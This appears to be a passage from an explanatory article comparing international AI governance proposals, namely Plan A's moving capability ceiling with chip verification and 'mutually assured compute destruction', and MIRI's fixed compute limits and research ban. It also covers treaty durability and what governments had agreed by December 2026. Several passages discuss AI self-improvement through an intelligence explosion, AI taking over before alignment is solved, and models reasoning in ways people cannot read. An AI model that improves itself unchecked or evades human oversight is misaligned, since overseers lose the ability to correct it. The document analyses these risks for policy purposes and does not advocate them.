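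Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be 32 times as long by then. A ceiling that looked sensible when Congress passed the law could be far below the capabilities of the models in use when the law took effect.

### Plan A's moving ceiling

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs. Plan A would bind both countries by controlling chips. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. The United States and China could put inspectors in the factories, which would ship chips only to licensed buyers. To find existing chips, the two countries would check sales records and look for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of these chips. The chips would then go to registered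 data centres that each country could audit.

Companies would keep training models in those data centres, below a ceiling that both countries raised at the same time and by the same amount. The countries would stop raising it at about the level of the most capable humans, where people can still judge whether an AI is behaving well.

Companies would also publish their training code and algorithms but keep their models' parameters secret. Outsiders could then spot a dangerous method and ask governments to ban it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that companies would have less reason to race if rivals could copy every improvement. They would also have less reason to pay for safety research, so governments would subsidise it.

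However, a secret project could use the same publications. The author estimates that such a project could use 38 percent of the world's progress in capability under full publication, but only 7 percent if researchers and auditors worked in long-term isolation. With that isolation, the public would learn almost nothing about the research. Plan A therefore tries to get most of its progress from additional chips, which are easier to guard than ideas. Extra computing power would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text.

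The plan would enforce the deal through *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country's forces could easily reach the other's data centres. The chips would work only while they received encrypted messages from the rival country. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centres to keep the other from capturing them, and fall back on a smaller reserve of chips.

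One critic objects that the AI Futures Project's plan says little about how the countries would settle a dispute before it escalated. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to learn on the job, and the American president and Xi Jinping argue over the phone until they agree to ban the method. Experts might disagree for weeks about whether a line of AI research broke the rules, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. The project replied that bargaining with full information would still be better than the present race, and that it would welcome a better procedure.

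### MIRI's fixed ceiling

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much lower ceiling. They work at MIRI, and their agreement is a detailed version of what Plan A's authors call Plan S. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit training by the number of operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
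|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Allowed |

People could keep using existing models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took almost six times the upper limit to train, so nobody could legally train a new frontier model from scratch with today's methods.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and five years to reach 10²⁴. At monitored sites, inspectors would at first have constant physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

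The agreement also bans research that would make AI more capable or violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but think a limit on training would soon fail without it. They estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, though other estimates differ. The table shows how long a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would take to fit under each limit if research continued.

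| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years to reach 10²⁴ | Years to reach 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Patel and Han) | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 | 5.1 |

To keep such a model above the upper limit for 30 years, the research ban would have to hold the improvement to about 17 percent a year. Many improvements help small training runs less than large ones, so the limits might last somewhat longer than the table suggests. But a single breakthrough could also shorten that time by several years.

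Enforcing the research ban would be harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would be evidence of illegal research. The coalition would respond to open violations with sanctions first, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

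The agreement may already need updating. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI can do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were relying heavily on research agents.

### Whether to wait with stronger AI or without it

Both designs are meant to delay superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. They differ on whether to build top-human AI in the meantime.

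*Five counterintuitive insights* argues that the amount of relevant safety work matters more than the number of years. Solving alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed, and lessons from weak systems may not apply to stronger ones. Its author puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50 percent after ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and the first is more optimistic than the estimate from Kokotajlo, who gives the same plan a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

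Scher and colleagues doubt that AI weak enough to control could solve alignment quickly. Stronger AI would have a better chance, but might take over first. Once AI can take over, researchers can't learn from a failed alignment method and try again. They accept that a very cautious developer might succeed with AI help, but call the attempt "an irresponsible gamble". They would lift the halt only after certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research.

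A fixed limit is also simpler to follow. Under Plan A, officials have to keep deciding whether the next increase is safe, and one bad decision could be fatal. Plan S postpones those decisions until the halt ends.

The choice is less stark than when MIRI's researchers wrote their agreement, because a halt at today's level would keep models that can already reduce some well-understood alignment failures. Plan A's extra benefit would come mostly from better work on conceptual questions, where current models are weak. But AI's answers to those questions are the hardest to check. This favours getting as much as possible out of present models before raising the ceiling, provided the deal lasts long enough for the ceiling to be raised later.

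### How long a deal might last

Alexander cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before expiring in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) finds that over the past 20 years the United States and Russia have ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties. A treaty can still do a lot of good before it ends. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the treaty on missile defences guided American policy for more than two decades.

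Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A gives its deal a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, a deal would have a 27 percent chance of lasting 20 years and a 14 percent chance of lasting 30. The odds would be better if the early years were the most dangerous, but the risk is still a serious problem for a halt that may need to last decades.

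Secret projects are another threat. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China would sign an AI agreement intending to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies obey. *Introducing Plan A* proposes inspections designed on the assumption that both sides would cheat if they could. It supposes that China uses the 1.5 percent of computing power that inspectors miss to build military AI, and calculates that this AI would need more than a decade to improve itself enough to give China a decisive advantage.

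*Five counterintuitive insights* separately estimates that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing power. It gives a 20 percent chance that some secret project would overtake the deal or force the others to respond. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

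In the scenario, China hides the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s for such a project. At the speed used above, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in six days, so the project could easily train a model of today's size. But it would lack the computing power for the many experiments needed to go much further. A long halt gives it more time for those experiments, and if legal AI isn't improving, even a slow secret project could eventually get ahead.

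Under Plan A, legal computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033. To keep the amount of hidden computing power the same, inspectors would have to account for 99.985 percent of all chips instead of 98.5 percent. That may be possible for new chips, which inspectors could track from the factory.

### Davidson's "dry tinder"

Growth in computing power also makes the collapse of an agreement more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares building new data centres to putting up flammable buildings while trying to contain a fire. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster.

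| Year the deal fails | Growth in computing power | Speed-up | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

A country that broke the deal could also start using every algorithm the other countries had published but banned. More companies and countries would be able to do this, so each would have more reason to fear that another would act first.

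How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. If Plan A has a 52 percent chance of holding for ten years, and a 95 percent chance of success if it does, someone who gives an ordinary race only a 20 percent chance of going well should still want the deal. Even if a collapse cut that 20 percent to 5 percent, the overall chance of success under Plan A would be 52 percent. Someone who gives the ordinary race a 90 percent chance, and thinks a collapse would cut it to 50 percent, should prefer no deal, because the overall chance under Plan A would be 73 percent.

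Davidson doubts that mutually assured compute destruction would remove the danger. A country might need days to detect a violation and destroy the data centres, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over. It might also decide not to act, because the fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks could also prevent enforcement. If the United States cheated, China might not destroy American data centres because it would lose its own in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Friedman adds that such exposed targets could tempt a country to strike first during a false alarm.

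Davidson would start by freezing the construction of chips and chip factories and raising capability slowly through better software. If that proved too dangerous, governments could allow more chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy data centres the economy had come to depend on. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and more efficient models may reason in ways people can't read. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

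### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government had accepted a capability ceiling by early December 2026. In the United States, six companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, under which they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters (December 2026).

Trump said after meeting Xi in November that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The two countries had already set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November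 2026) notes that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

Plan A is a long way from this, and Friedman reports that its authors give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. The terms that would attract China, including access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are also the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. Much of the verification technology is behind schedule or doesn't exist yet. Some checks could start sooner. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power, its rough location and how much of it is used for training among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future.

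Friedman would begin with small, reversible steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities and limited visits to declared civilian data centres. MIRI's researchers also propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The channel for reporting incidents is one such step, but the United States and China have not announced any inspections of each other's data centres.
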